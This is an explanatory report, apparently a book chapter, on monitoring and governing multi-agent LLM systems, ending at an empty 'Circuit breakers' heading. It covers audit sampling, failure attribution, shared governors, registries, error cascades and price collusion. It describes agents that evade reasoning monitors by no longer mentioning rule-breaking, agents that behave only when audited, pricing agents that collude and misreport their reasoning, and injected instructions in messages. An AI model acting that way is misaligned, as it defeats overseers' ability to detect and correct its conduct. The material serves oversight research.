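When harm is rare, most of an auditor's alarms are false, just as most of a governor's vetoes are. Suppose a million transactions include 100 harmful ones, and an auditor catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 is real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take people about 841 hours, and they would probably stop looking carefully long before the end.

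The retailer can do much better by running a careful check on the alarms before a person sees them. Suppose the careful check detects 90 percent of harmful transactions, clears 99 percent of harmless ones and costs 10 cents. The table compares several arrangements and leaves out the small cost of the cheap check.

| Arrangement | Harmful transactions caught | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real | Cost of careful checks |
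|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | None |
| Careful check on everything | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | $100,000 |
| Cheap check, then careful check | about 86 | 100 | 46% | $1,009 |
| Looser cheap check (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%), then careful check | about 89 | 500 | 15% | $5,009 |

When the quick check is followed by the careful one, people review about 185 alarms, which takes around 15 hours, but the auditor misses about 14 harmful transactions instead of 5. Setting the quick check to flag more transactions catches about 4 of those 14 but adds 400 false alarms. That may be worthwhile for payments but probably not for kettle orders that the retailer can still cancel.

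As with a governor's layers, the careful check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first check. If it cleared only half of the false alarms, people would still have about 5,000 to review. The careful check should therefore use different evidence, such as the supplier's records, instead of rereading the same order.

The share of alarms that are real can also vary widely for the same method. When Guo and colleagues flagged a decision as mishandling its source, the flagged decision was the error that decided the outcome in 59.5 percent of cases on one set of traces and 11.9 percent on another. All of those traces came from failed runs, so the share would probably be lower in live traffic, where most runs succeed.

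### Auditing a sample

If even the cheap check is too expensive to run on everything, the auditor can check a random sample. An auditor that examines 5 percent of actions and recognises 80 percent of the violations it sees has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 percent chance of catching any one violation. For an agent that offends 20 times, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.04)^20 = 1 − 0.96^20 ≈ 56 percent

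Laws and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how often to test a registry with requests whose correct answers they know. The formula shows that sampling works best against frequent violations. An agent that offends once has a 96 percent chance of escaping, and it has to offend 74 times before the chance of catching it reaches 95 percent. The retailer should therefore audit every irreversible action, such as a payment to a new supplier, and sample the rest.

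The formula also assumes that the auditor has an independent 80 percent chance of recognising each violation. But it may recognise four kinds of violation out of five and miss the fifth every time. If an agent always commits the same kind of violation, the chance of catching it after 20 violations is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^20), or about 51 percent, and can never exceed 80 percent.

The unit of sampling also matters. The four kettle orders look suspicious only when seen together, and a 5 percent sample of individual orders has just a 1.4 percent chance of including two or more of them. If the auditor instead reads every order from 5 percent of days, it has a 5 percent chance of seeing all four. The choice of days should be random and secret, because an agent that can tell when an audit is coming may follow the rules only then.

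### Finding which agent caused a fault

Attribution means finding which agent in a chain caused a fault, and at which step. Researchers measure how often a method identifies the right agent (agent accuracy) and how often it identifies the right step (step accuracy). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because one agent may act many times, so a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

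*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, an early benchmark for finding the first decisive error in a failed task. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in about 51 to 55 percent of cases.

Better records improve these results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with complete traces. An auditor agent that could search the traces named the right agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. Without the agents' inputs and the system description, these figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. Letting the auditor rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3 percent. In these tests the auditor knew the correct answer to the task, which a real auditor often would not.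 Without that answer, accuracy with complete traces fell to 59.1 percent for the agent and 26.1 percent for the step.

Results from October 2026 are better. Guo and colleagues tested their method on five sets of failures without giving it the correct answers.

| Failures | How they arose | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built systems | Naturally | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | Naturally | 66.7% | 54.0% |
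| Magentic-One | Planted by researchers | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN | Planted by researchers | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| MetaGPT | Planted by researchers | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Average accuracy is 66.8 percent for the agent and 57.6 percent for the step, but the first two rows are probably a better guide for the retailer because its failures will arise naturally. On the Magentic-One traces, step accuracy fell from 78.8 percent for runs of four to seven agent steps to 56.1 percent for longer ones. An attribution this uncertain gives a person a good place to start looking, but it would be a poor basis for demanding money from the supplier.

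People do not always agree on the cause either. Before they discussed their answers, the experts who labelled failures for Chen and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Definitions of "cause" also differ. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a later agent if that agent was supposed to catch the error and missed it, because the system could still have recovered. If the retailer had a checking agent to confirm failed purchases, the repeated kettle orders would count under this definition as the checking agent's failure, rather than that of the buying agent that misread the reply. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records several experts' views of each failure to account for such ambiguity.

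Attribution is much harder when logs are missing. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote what. With all names stripped from the text, the method identified the right agent only 22 to 24 percent of the time, compared with at most about 4 percent for other methods.

### How far can an auditor rely on stated reasoning?

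An agent's written reasoning is often the easiest part of a trace to read, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The model writes its reasoning before the tool call, but that reasoning may omit things that influenced the call. Training that rewards only the result does not penalise a plausible explanation that leaves out the real cause.

An auditor can sometimes test an agent's explanation by running the agent again with one change to its input. Suppose the buying agent chooses a supplier and gives faster delivery as the reason. The auditor then shows it the same quotes in reverse order. If the agent now chooses a slower supplier and still cites delivery, the order of the quotes probably affected the choice, and the explanation left that out.

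Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the agent's reasoning out of their recorder. They argue that it varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Omitting it goes too far when a company is allowed to keep it, because reasoning can provide good leads. If the buying agent writes that it is splitting an order to stay under a spending limit, the auditor should investigate. But an innocent explanation should not clear an agent whose orders look wrong.

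The agent's reasoning becomes less useful to the auditor if the retailer trains the agent to lower the auditor's score. Suppose the agent splits orders to avoid the limit in 100 runs and mentions this in its reasoning in 90 of them, and the auditor flags those 90. Training can reduce the flags by teaching the agent either to stop splitting orders or to stop mentioning it, and both lower the score equally. If splitting orders also helps the agent finish its tasks, training may well teach it to stop mentioning the splits. When the flags fall to five, the retailer cannot tell whether the agent still splits orders in five runs or in 100.

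A company can create the same pressure without any training, by repeatedly choosing whichever model or prompt raises the fewest alarms. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last, and informative reasoning could easily be one of those properties.

The retailer can still train the agent on violations the auditor has confirmed in the order book, since split orders appear there whatever the agent writes. But the agent might learn to break rules in ways the order book does not record. The retailer should therefore keep at least one check, such as a monthly reconciliation with suppliers' invoices, out of both training and model selection. It can then use that check to see whether violations have fallen along with the alarms.

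## Who can oversee agents that belong to different organisations?

A governor can veto only the actions that pass through it, and an auditor can read only the records it is given. A company can arrange both for its own agents, but it needs another company's agreement to oversee that company's agents. Without that agreement, it can control only what its own agents do and whom they deal with.

### Three governance cases

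Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may share a framework, or the agents may have no common authority. These differences largely decide who can do what:

| Case | Who can veto | Who can audit | Who can compel a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all agents | That organisation, for every action | That organisation, from complete records | That organisation, within its own systems |
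| Several organisations share a framework | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework's operator for whatever crosses its platform | Each organisation from its own records, plus whatever the agreement obliges others to share | The operator during a waiting period, and an arbitrator after that |
| No common authority | Each organisation, for its own agents only | Each organisation, from its own records and public ones | Nobody except a court with jurisdiction |

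The retailer in the kettle example governs all 200 of its own agents, so its governor and auditor can oversee everything those agents do to one another. But a company can also deal with an agent it doesn't govern without knowing it. For example, the retailer might build a chat agent for its customers, and a customer might send a shopping agent to chat with it.

The retailer, supplier and carrier would share a framework if they all traded on one marketplace. Such a framework combines an agreement on obligations, liability and disputes with an infrastructure of message formats, identity checks and logs. Reid and colleagues compare the framework to international aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because everyone follows the same rules.

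Even with a framework, reversing a deal is hard. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its buying agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller did nothing wrong, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The agent should have checked its authority again just before committing. The marketplace could also complete each deal in stages, giving both companies a clearance period in which to cancel.

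Where there is no common authority, Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as possibly hostile. A company can then either restrict its agent to a narrow task or use voluntary standards to check whom it is dealing with. Some transactions fall between having a common authority and having none. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. A retailer could use it to pay an unknown supplier, and they would share a framework for the payment but not for the quality of the goods.

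Most of these arrangements prepare for systems that companies have yet to build. Reid and colleagues conclude from conversations with industry in mid-2026 that organisations rarely design agents to coordinate with one another, even internally. Agents made by the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

### Electronic institutions

Researchers worked on this problem long before language-model agents existed. From about 2000, Marc Esteva, Carles Sierra, Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues in Spain developed electronic institutions, in which software agents written by different people could trade without anyone inspecting their code. The researchers modelled these institutions on auction houses, which control who may enter, who may speak and what a bid commits the bidder to, without knowing how bidders think.

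Their standard example was a Spanish fish market, where the auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer accepts one. The researchers divided the market into "scenes", such as admission, auction and settlement. Each scene had fixed roles and a script that specified which role could send which message at each point. Rules also linked the scenes, so that a buyer who had won fish had to pay before leaving.

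Designers wrote the roles, scripts and rules in an editor called ISLANDER. Software called AMELI, which Esteva and colleagues presented in 2004, then ran the institution. AMELI gave each outside agent its own governor, and the agent could speak to the others only through it. For each message, the governor and the software that managed the scene went through roughly these steps:

1. Check that the agent's role may send this type of message.
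2. Check that the script allows the message at this point in the scene.
3. Check the content against any limits, such as a rule that each price must be lower than the last.
4. If the message passes, deliver it and update the state of the scene. Otherwise, refuse it.

None of these steps requires access to an agent's code or reasoning, so the agents could be of any design. The kettle companies could write a purchase as a scene like this:

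| State of the purchase | Who may speak | Permitted message | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Buyer | Request a quote | Waiting for a quote |
| Waiting for a quote | Seller | Quote a price | Quoted |
| Quoted | Buyer | Accept or decline | Ordered or closed |
| Ordered | Seller | Confirm | Closed |

If the buying agent tries to accept the same quote twice, its governor refuses the second message because the purchase is no longer in the "quoted" state. The script also makes the agent's original mistake less likely, because the reply "no truck available" would belong to a separate transport scene and wouldn't look like an answer about the purchase. But the buying agent could still open a new purchase and order another 400 kettles. To prevent that, the institution needs a rule that covers several scenes, such as a ban on reordering an item while an earlier order is on its way.

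AMELI's approach suits an auction house better than most commerce, because someone has to define every role and write every script in advance, and all participants have to use the same vocabulary. Its governors, like any others, also miss anything that doesn't pass through them, such as a side deal made by email.

### What carries over to language-model agents

A governor of this kind can still oversee a language-model agent because it doesn't depend on how the agent works, but the messages are harder to check. Agents in the fish market exchanged short formal messages with fixed meanings. Language-model agents can exchange ordinary prose, so a valid quote may also contain an instruction that hijacks the agent reading it. A governor that checks only the sender's role and the message type would let that instruction through.

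Agents can coordinate better if structured forms replace prose wherever possible. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which poor coordination between agents caused roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems, and they rate structured forms among the most useful technical fixes. For example, an empty field for the departure airport makes a booking agent stop and ask for the missing information instead of guessing it from a vague sentence.

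Forms don't guarantee a shared meaning, though. In another of their examples, a buyer and a supplier exchange an order for coffee with the quantity "18" and the delivery date "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents restate the terms before either commits. Their restatements have to spell out the units and the month, or they will match and the misunderstanding will go unnoticed.

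Full scripts would also remove much of the usefulness of language-model agents, such as their ability to negotiate an unusual deal. A sensible compromise is to let the agents negotiate freely but script the steps that bind someone, such as accepting an order or releasing a payment. The governor can then enforce strict rules on those few messages, and a model can check the rest.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose an institution that would give agents more freedom than a script does, though their proposal is theoretical. Its "governance graph" defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how to record and review evidence. They want to set rewards and penalties so that following the rules is each agent's best option. But a penalty comes after the act, so it suits late deliveries better than leaked secrets. It also has to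 fall on someone who can change the agent's behaviour, so the institution has to know who owns the agent.

### Identity, registries and status reports

Laws and colleagues describe SAGA, a system for controlling contact between agents, in which a central service called the Provider verifies a person's identity and then registers that person's agents. Each agent has a policy on which other agents may contact it and how often.

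To reach the selling agent, the buying agent asks the Provider. If the selling agent's policy allows the contact, the Provider sends the buying agent the contact details and a one-time key. The two agents use the key to create a token, which expires after a set time or number of requests. The buying agent then has to ask the Provider again, and the Provider can refuse if the supplier has since changed the selling agent's policy.

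This ties each agent to a person who can answer for it, but it doesn't show whether the agent behaves well, so some projects add reputation scores to their registries. Reid and colleagues point out that these scores come from agents' reports about one another, so the agents could inflate or sabotage them. Registries of tools have a similar weakness. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which the share of public tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later. There may also be nobody responsible for removing a bad tool.

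Companies also need a common way to report what their agents are doing. Without one, every monitoring tool needs a separate connection to every agent framework. Five frameworks and four tools would need 20 connections, but with a shared format they would need only nine, one for each framework and tool.

The Agent Status Protocol from Gosmar and colleagues is a proposal for such a format. Each agent sends short messages to a status server, which shows the results to people and other software. The protocol describes an agent along five separate dimensions:

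| Dimension | Example for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Busy, but able to take more work |
| Health | Rate-limited by its model provider |
| Task | Waiting for approval |
| Floor (its turn in a conversation) | Has asked to speak |
| Governance | Under review |

The server doesn't rely only on what agents report about themselves. It marks silent agents as unreachable, and if an agent also reports how many steps it has completed, the server can tell whether it is slow or stuck. A guardrail can mark another agent as quarantined, and that agent cannot clear the mark. An operator's decision takes precedence over the guardrail's.

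If the selling agent had reported its task as completed, the buying agent's governor could have seen that the purchase had gone through and might have stopped the repeated kettle orders. But the selling agent would have had to report to a server that the retailer could read. The protocol assumes that each deployment runs its own server, and version 0.1 doesn't cover how to combine several servers. It also doesn't settle what happens if the retailer's operator wants to quarantine the supplier's agent and the supplier's operator disagrees. Gosmar and colleagues present the protocol as a draft for discussion that no standards body has endorsed, and they suggest a first trial with two or three agents.

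### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a more ambitious design, in which the agents write some of the rules themselves. The design divides power into three branches. Agents propose rules and vote on them, ordinary software carries out the work within those rules, and people judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. *AgentCity* uses a public blockchain, which anyone can read.

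The contracts have three levels. People write the foundational ones, which no agent can change. Below these are contracts that set out procedures, such as how to pass a rule. At the third level, the agents write contracts for particular tasks. So the kettle companies' agents could agree on a deadline or a budget, but they couldn't change the rules for judging their own performance. Each agent can be traced to a human owner, who bears the penalties. If people are slow to respond to a problem, software can freeze suspect work automatically.

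Ruan and Zhang use a simple measure of how much of a system one owner can see:

inspectability = connections the owner can see / all connections

Suppose the three kettle companies' systems have 12 connections between services, and the retailer can see five of them. Its inspectability is 5/12, or about 42 percent. If a public ledger records all 12, this rises to 100 percent. The measure covers only which services connect to which, so a service could have all its connections on the ledger and still do something harmful internally.

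AgentCity's main claim is that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the agents as a group will also behave well. This inference is doubtful because reasonable owners have opposing interests, and what is good for each of them may be bad for their customers. For example, a selling agent that charges the retailer as much as it can is perfectly aligned with its owner.

Letting participants make their own rules has better support. Ruan and Zhang cite experiments by the economist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues in which people shared a common resource. Groups that could not communicate achieved 37 percent of the possible benefit, while groups that could talk repeatedly and agree on their own penalties achieved 97 to 100 percent. In a later replication, language-model agents also reached 100 percent with agreements and penalties, but failed when they could only talk.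 Agents' promises to one another may therefore have little effect unless something enforces them.

Ruan and Zhang pre-registered an experiment to test AgentCity with 50 to 1,000 agents that share a limited pool of resources and produce goods together. It covers how the agents divide labour, whether they can govern themselves, and whether this still works as their number grows. Even a successful experiment would leave a large gap, because the design relies on trusted "clerk" agents, which register the other agents, run the debates, inspect the process and turn agreements into code. A clerk that wrote a dishonest contract could do more damage than any ordinary agent. Ruan and Zhang leave untrustworthy clerks to future work.

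### When the overseer is faulty or dishonest

Laws and colleagues examine this problem in SAGA, whose Provider is also a machine that everyone else has to trust. They carried out several attacks available to a compromised Provider. Such a Provider could register users without checking who they are, give out keys for contacts that a policy forbids, or steal private data. It could also discard a valid user's registration while confirming that it had succeeded. SAGA allows each person to register only once, so a corrupted entry might lock someone out even after the operator repairs the system. If the supplier ran the Provider, it could secretly keep the retailer's agent from reaching a cheaper rival.

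Ordinary backups protect a service against crashes, but not against dishonest machines. A common method runs the service on 2f + 1 machines and keeps it working if up to f of them crash, so a service on three machines can survive one crash. But a dishonest machine can send false answers instead of going silent as a crashed one does. Engineers call such arbitrary misbehaviour Byzantine.

The standard defence against f dishonest machines uses 3f + 1 machines and requires 2f + 1 of them to agree on each decision. To tolerate one dishonest machine, the companies need four machines and the agreement of three. Any two groups of three share at least two machines. At most one of those is dishonest, so at least one honest machine takes part in both decisions, and it will not approve two that contradict each other.

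When Laws and colleagues tested this protection, the protected system handled the most common requests at about 1 percent of the ordinary system's rate. Reconciling the Provider's logs, as an auditor would, slows the system far less. So does having agents send the Provider test requests, which preserved about 85 percent of the throughput. Both methods find misconduct only after it has begun, which may be too late to stop a payment.

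Laws and colleagues also built a hybrid, which gives the full protection only to agents that need it. At best, its requests took twice as long as in the ordinary system. The kettle companies could use the protected part for agents that make payments and the ordinary part for agents that read stock figures.

Extra machines help only if different organisations control them. If the supplier runs all four, it can make all four give false results. If the retailer, the supplier, the carrier and an outside firm each run one, no single company can falsify a decision, though two acting together might.

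### Privacy, trade secrets and conflicting policies

A shared governor that reads every order has access to detailed information about the companies it serves, such as how many kettles the retailer sells, what the supplier charges other customers and how full the carrier's trucks are. A rival would pay well for this information. Competitors might also be able to read a company's budgets and deadlines in AgentCity's public contracts.

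The companies can reduce the risk by sharing less. The Agent Status Protocol bans prompts, outputs and user data from its messages, though Gosmar and colleagues warn that status alone reveals which systems a company has and when they fail. A buyer can use cryptography to prove that it has enough money without revealing its balance. An agent can also work with placeholders for customers' details, while separate software fills in only those that the recipient may see. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data.

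Each of these measures also limits what the overseer can check. A governor that sees only an order number and an amount can enforce a spending cap, but it cannot detect that a message reveals the retailer's maximum price. The retailer's own governor, which is allowed to read the message, has to make that check. It is therefore reasonable to give the shared governor only the facts it needs for its own rules.

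The companies' policies may also conflict. When both policies are bans, the governor can apply both by letting an order go ahead only if neither company forbids it. This doesn't work for duties. If the retailer's policy requires all parties to keep delivery records for seven years, and the carrier's own policy requires it to delete them after 90 days, the carrier has to break one of the policies.

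Legal systems handle such conflicts by ranking rules. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) presents a formal method in which higher-level rules constrain lower-level ones, as a human rights charter constrains national law. The software checks whether a concrete rule would violate a more abstract one. It then finds the smallest changes that would make the rule comply. King applied the checking step to European rules on data retention. If the marketplace had a higher rule that companies may keep records only as long as disputes require, the software could flag the seven-year policy and propose a shorter period.

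This method needs someone to translate the policies into formal logic, and words such as "reasonable" are hard to translate. It also needs a higher authority that all the companies accept. Companies with no common authority can still compare their agents' policies before they trade, and decline to trade if the policies are incompatible.

### Who would run a shared governor?

A marketplace is the most obvious host for an overseeing agent, because its members' messages already pass through it and it can suspend those who break the rules. But the marketplace may also sell the same products as a retailer that uses it. Reid and colleagues treat a platform's own agents as ordinary participants, which is fair in principle, but the retailer would still be showing its orders to a competitor.

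A large software vendor could also run the governor, which its customers might find convenient at first. But each vendor might build an identity system that works best with its own agents, and Reid and colleagues note that nobody is yet clearly responsible for making these systems work together. If the retailer and the supplier use different vendors, their governors may not recognise each other's agents.

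Even on a public blockchain, which no single company runs, someone writes the foundational rules and may profit from their adoption. AgentCity's two creators both work for the NetX Foundation. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not gone through peer review, presents the foundation's blockchain as the base for an economy of agents, with a token called $NETX for deposits and penalties. The financial interest doesn't make the design wrong, but companies should ask for independent tests before they adopt it. Ruan acknowledges that the design needs more theoretical work on when participants would accept a decentralised organisation's decisions.

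For high-value trade, a consortium of the companies involved is probably the best host for a shared governor. Its members can divide the machines among themselves, as in the four-machine example, and agree on what the governor may see. Consortia are slow to set up and tend to favour their founding firms, so they should keep the governor's job small. It could check each agent's identity and current authority, give every order a unique number and hold large orders for a clearance period. Each company's own governor would do everything else.

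Even a good consortium covers only its members. A regulator could require companies to join, but only within its own jurisdiction. When the buying agent finds a cheap supplier that doesn't belong to any common framework, the retailer has to rely on its own safeguards. It might cap a first order at $200 and pay by a method that lets it dispute the charge.

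## How can harm that arises between agents be detected and stopped?

A governor can judge every action correctly by its rules while the agents still cause harm together. A false statement may look reasonable to each agent that repeats it, and two sellers may settle on high prices without either breaking a rule. An overseer has to measure what happens across many agents to detect such harm. Stopping it requires blocking enough of the messages that spread it, changing what the agents gain from it, or slowing the whole group down.

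### How one error spreads

In the kettle example, suppose a port is closed until noon, but the booking agent reports that it is closed until Friday. The buying agent switches to a more expensive supplier, the selling agent delays its shipments, and another of the retailer's agents warns the shops about shortages. A governor that checks permissions and amounts will allow all of these actions, because each is a sensible response to what the agent was told.

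In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a single error spreads in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on it, even in some teams where one agent was assigned to review the work. An agent probably trusts its instructions more than another agent's message, so ordinary mistakes may spread less easily.

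In the two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, an error planted in that agent infected the whole team. When the error started with a worker instead, the infection rate was 9.7 percent in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other. A governor that can check only some messages should start with those from the central agent.

Errors also often go unnoticed for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error and its first symptom. Misread observations, like the buying agent's misreading of "no truck available", tended to take more steps to show symptoms than invented facts did. Meanwhile, other agents build on the error. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step, an average of one round of work already contained the error, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth step.

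### How much does a governor have to block?

The arithmetic is the same as for an infectious disease. Let R be the number of further faulty outputs that each faulty output causes. If R is 1.5, one fault leads to 1.5 in the next round, 2.25 in the round after that, and 1.5^10, or about 58, in the tenth. If a governor blocks a share b of these transmissions, each fault causes only R(1 − b) more. The faults die out when this is below 1, which means when

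b > 1 − 1/R

For an R of 1.5, the governor has to block more than one third.

| Share of transmissions blocked | Further faults per fault | Faults in round ten | Total faults through round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 58 | 171 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 6 | 32 |
| One third | 1.0 | 1 | 11 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 4 |

So a governor that misses half of all faulty messages can still stop this spread, though it would be a poor guard against a single bad payment. If errors spread faster, with an R of 5, it has to block more than 80 percent of faulty messages.

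The formula assumes that R stays the same from round to round and that there are always plenty of agents the error has not yet reached. R is also an average, so an error may die out by chance when R is above 1, or spread for a while when R is below 1.

The most doubtful assumption is that the governor has the same chance of blocking every faulty message. The messages in a cascade mostly repeat the same false claim, and a governor that misses the claim once will probably miss it again. If it always detects half of all false claims and never detects the rest, its average detection rate is 50 percent, but the claims it misses still spread at a rate of 1.5.

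Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured the first round of such a spread. They connected six copies of the model Grok 4.3 and planted one false claim. In the first round, an average of 0.667 other agents accepted the claim when each agent had two links, 1.333 with four links, and 1.667 with five. In every network, one third of the agents that heard the claim accepted it, so the extra links increased the spread only because more agents heard the claim. By the formula, a governor would need to block more than 25 percent of transmissions with four links per agent and more than 40 percent with five.

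The false claim never spread to most of the agents. In the 12 tasks that Niu and colleagues ran to the end, it reached an average of 20 percent of the other agents with two links and 33 percent with four or five. Each agent had its own source with a stated reliability, and only two of the six sources were less reliable than the false report appeared to be. Once those agents had accepted the claim, it could not spread further. The agents were also following a stated rule about which source to prefer, so we can infer little from the experiment about how gullible agents are in ordinary work.

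Cutting links can reduce R, but agents also use links to check their answers against each other. In an example from Niu and colleagues where each agent is right 65 percent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90 percent of the time. If agents accept each other's claims too readily, no network is both accurate enough and safe from spreading errors.

Xie and colleagues instead kept the links and added a governor to check the messages. The governor splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the governor blocks the message and returns it with the evidence. Depending on the setting, it either verifies uncertain claims or passes them on with a warning.

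In tests with planted false claims, the strictest setting kept 94 percent of final results free of the error, and the fastest kept 89 percent. With the checks on but blocking turned off, only 3.1 percent of results were clean, compared with 2.2 percent with no defence. Detecting an error therefore helps little unless something acts on the finding quickly.

The protection used a lot of tokens, about 57,600 per clean, usable result at the strictest setting and about 21,200 at the fastest. The governor could also look up answers in a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A retailer checking a claim about a port may not have one.

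### Prices that rise without an agreement

Suppose two suppliers sell the same kettle, which costs them $14, and their selling agents both charge $20. If one agent cut its price to $19, it would win customers until the other agent matched the cut. An agent that expects this may never cut its price. Economists call this tacit collusion, because each seller keeps its price high without any agreement. A governor that checks prices one at a time has no reason to object to $20.

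Fish and colleagues tested language-model agents in repeated pricing games. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in their prompts affected how far prices rose. The agents seemed to avoid price cuts partly because they expected retaliation.

High prices alone don't prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) explains that the evidence is how an agent would respond to a rival that undercut it. If two selling agents both charge $20, an auditor could test this by making one drop its price to $17 in a simulation. If the other responds with cuts that make undercutting unprofitable, the threat of retaliation may be keeping prices at $20. If it doesn't respond, the high price probably has another cause, such as an agent that is bad at setting prices.

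Reading the agents' reasoning is not enough to determine whether they are colluding. Lee and Park (2026) compared nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive*. The most collusive model reported that it meant to cooperate but misdescribed how it reached its prices. The model that described its reasoning most accurately still kept prices above the competitive level.

Simply telling agents to avoid collusion may help. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), this instruction brought prices down almost to cost, below the level that ordinary competition would produce. Mixing different types of agents also weakened collusion, although differences in model size alone had little effect.

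### Published rules and sanctions

Pierucci and colleagues doubt that agents will follow instructions when breaking them is profitable. Their January 2026 proposal, *Institutional AI*, uses a public governance graph in which every rule has an "or else" clause that states the penalty. Each point in the graph is a standing an agent can have. Each arrow is a permitted change of standing and specifies what evidence triggers it and how long it lasts.

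The simplest version has two standings, active and suspended, so a minor pricing anomaly leads to the same penalty as a deliberate cartel. This may deter careful agents from competing normally, while aggressive ones accept an occasional suspension and carry on. A second version adds a warning. The third has four standings (active, warning, fined and suspended), and agents can earn back their standing after each penalty.

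Two pieces of software apply the graph. The "Oracle" searches public records for violations, and the "Controller" imposes penalties. The Controller can make only the changes the published graph allows, and it logs each one.

### An experiment with fines

In a companion experiment, Pierucci and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms run by language models each made two products over many rounds. They could not talk to each other but could see past prices, quantities and profits.

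The figures from the replicated study show why firms would collude. The price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the firms make. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If both firms compete in both products, the price settles at about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, the price rises to $70 and customers get fewer goods, but each firm can earn $1,800, about $356 more.

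Pierucci and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion. In the third, software watched for suspicious patterns, such as firms moving together or dividing the products between them. It could warn a firm, fine it or suspend it from the market. Every firm also received a notice of its standing each round.

Fines started at 35 percent of the round's profit and rose to 75 and then 100 percent. To deter collusion, the chance of a fine multiplied by its size must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If a firm makes $1,800 in a round and $356 of that comes from colluding, a first-level fine is $630, and the chance of being fined has to exceed about 56 percent to deter the firm. At the top level, the fine is the full $1,800, so a 20 percent chance is enough.

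Each condition had 90 runs, with pairs of firms using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six combinations. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing two measures, specialisation and concentration, with the competitive outcome. Specialisation is how far a firm favoured one product. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly.

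| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (grade 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (the more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
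| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations. The written ban had no reliable effect, and with GPT-5 Mini in both firms, collusion was worse with the ban than without it. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one of these in 81 of the 90 runs.

The result is promising, but the study used the same two measures to help set the fines and grade the outcome. The firms may have learned to avoid looking specialised and concentrated without competing much harder. Lower profits don't prove that competition increased, because the fines caused part of the drop. A better test would also measure the prices customers paid, and would have one firm undercut its rivals to see whether they still retaliated.

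The ban's failure also conflicts with *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, in which a plain instruction worked. Pierucci and colleagues also found no sign that mixing models reliably disrupts collusion. The experiments used different games and models, which may explain the difference. A company should test an instruction on its own agents before relying on it, but including one alongside enforcement takes almost no effort.

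### Circuit breakers

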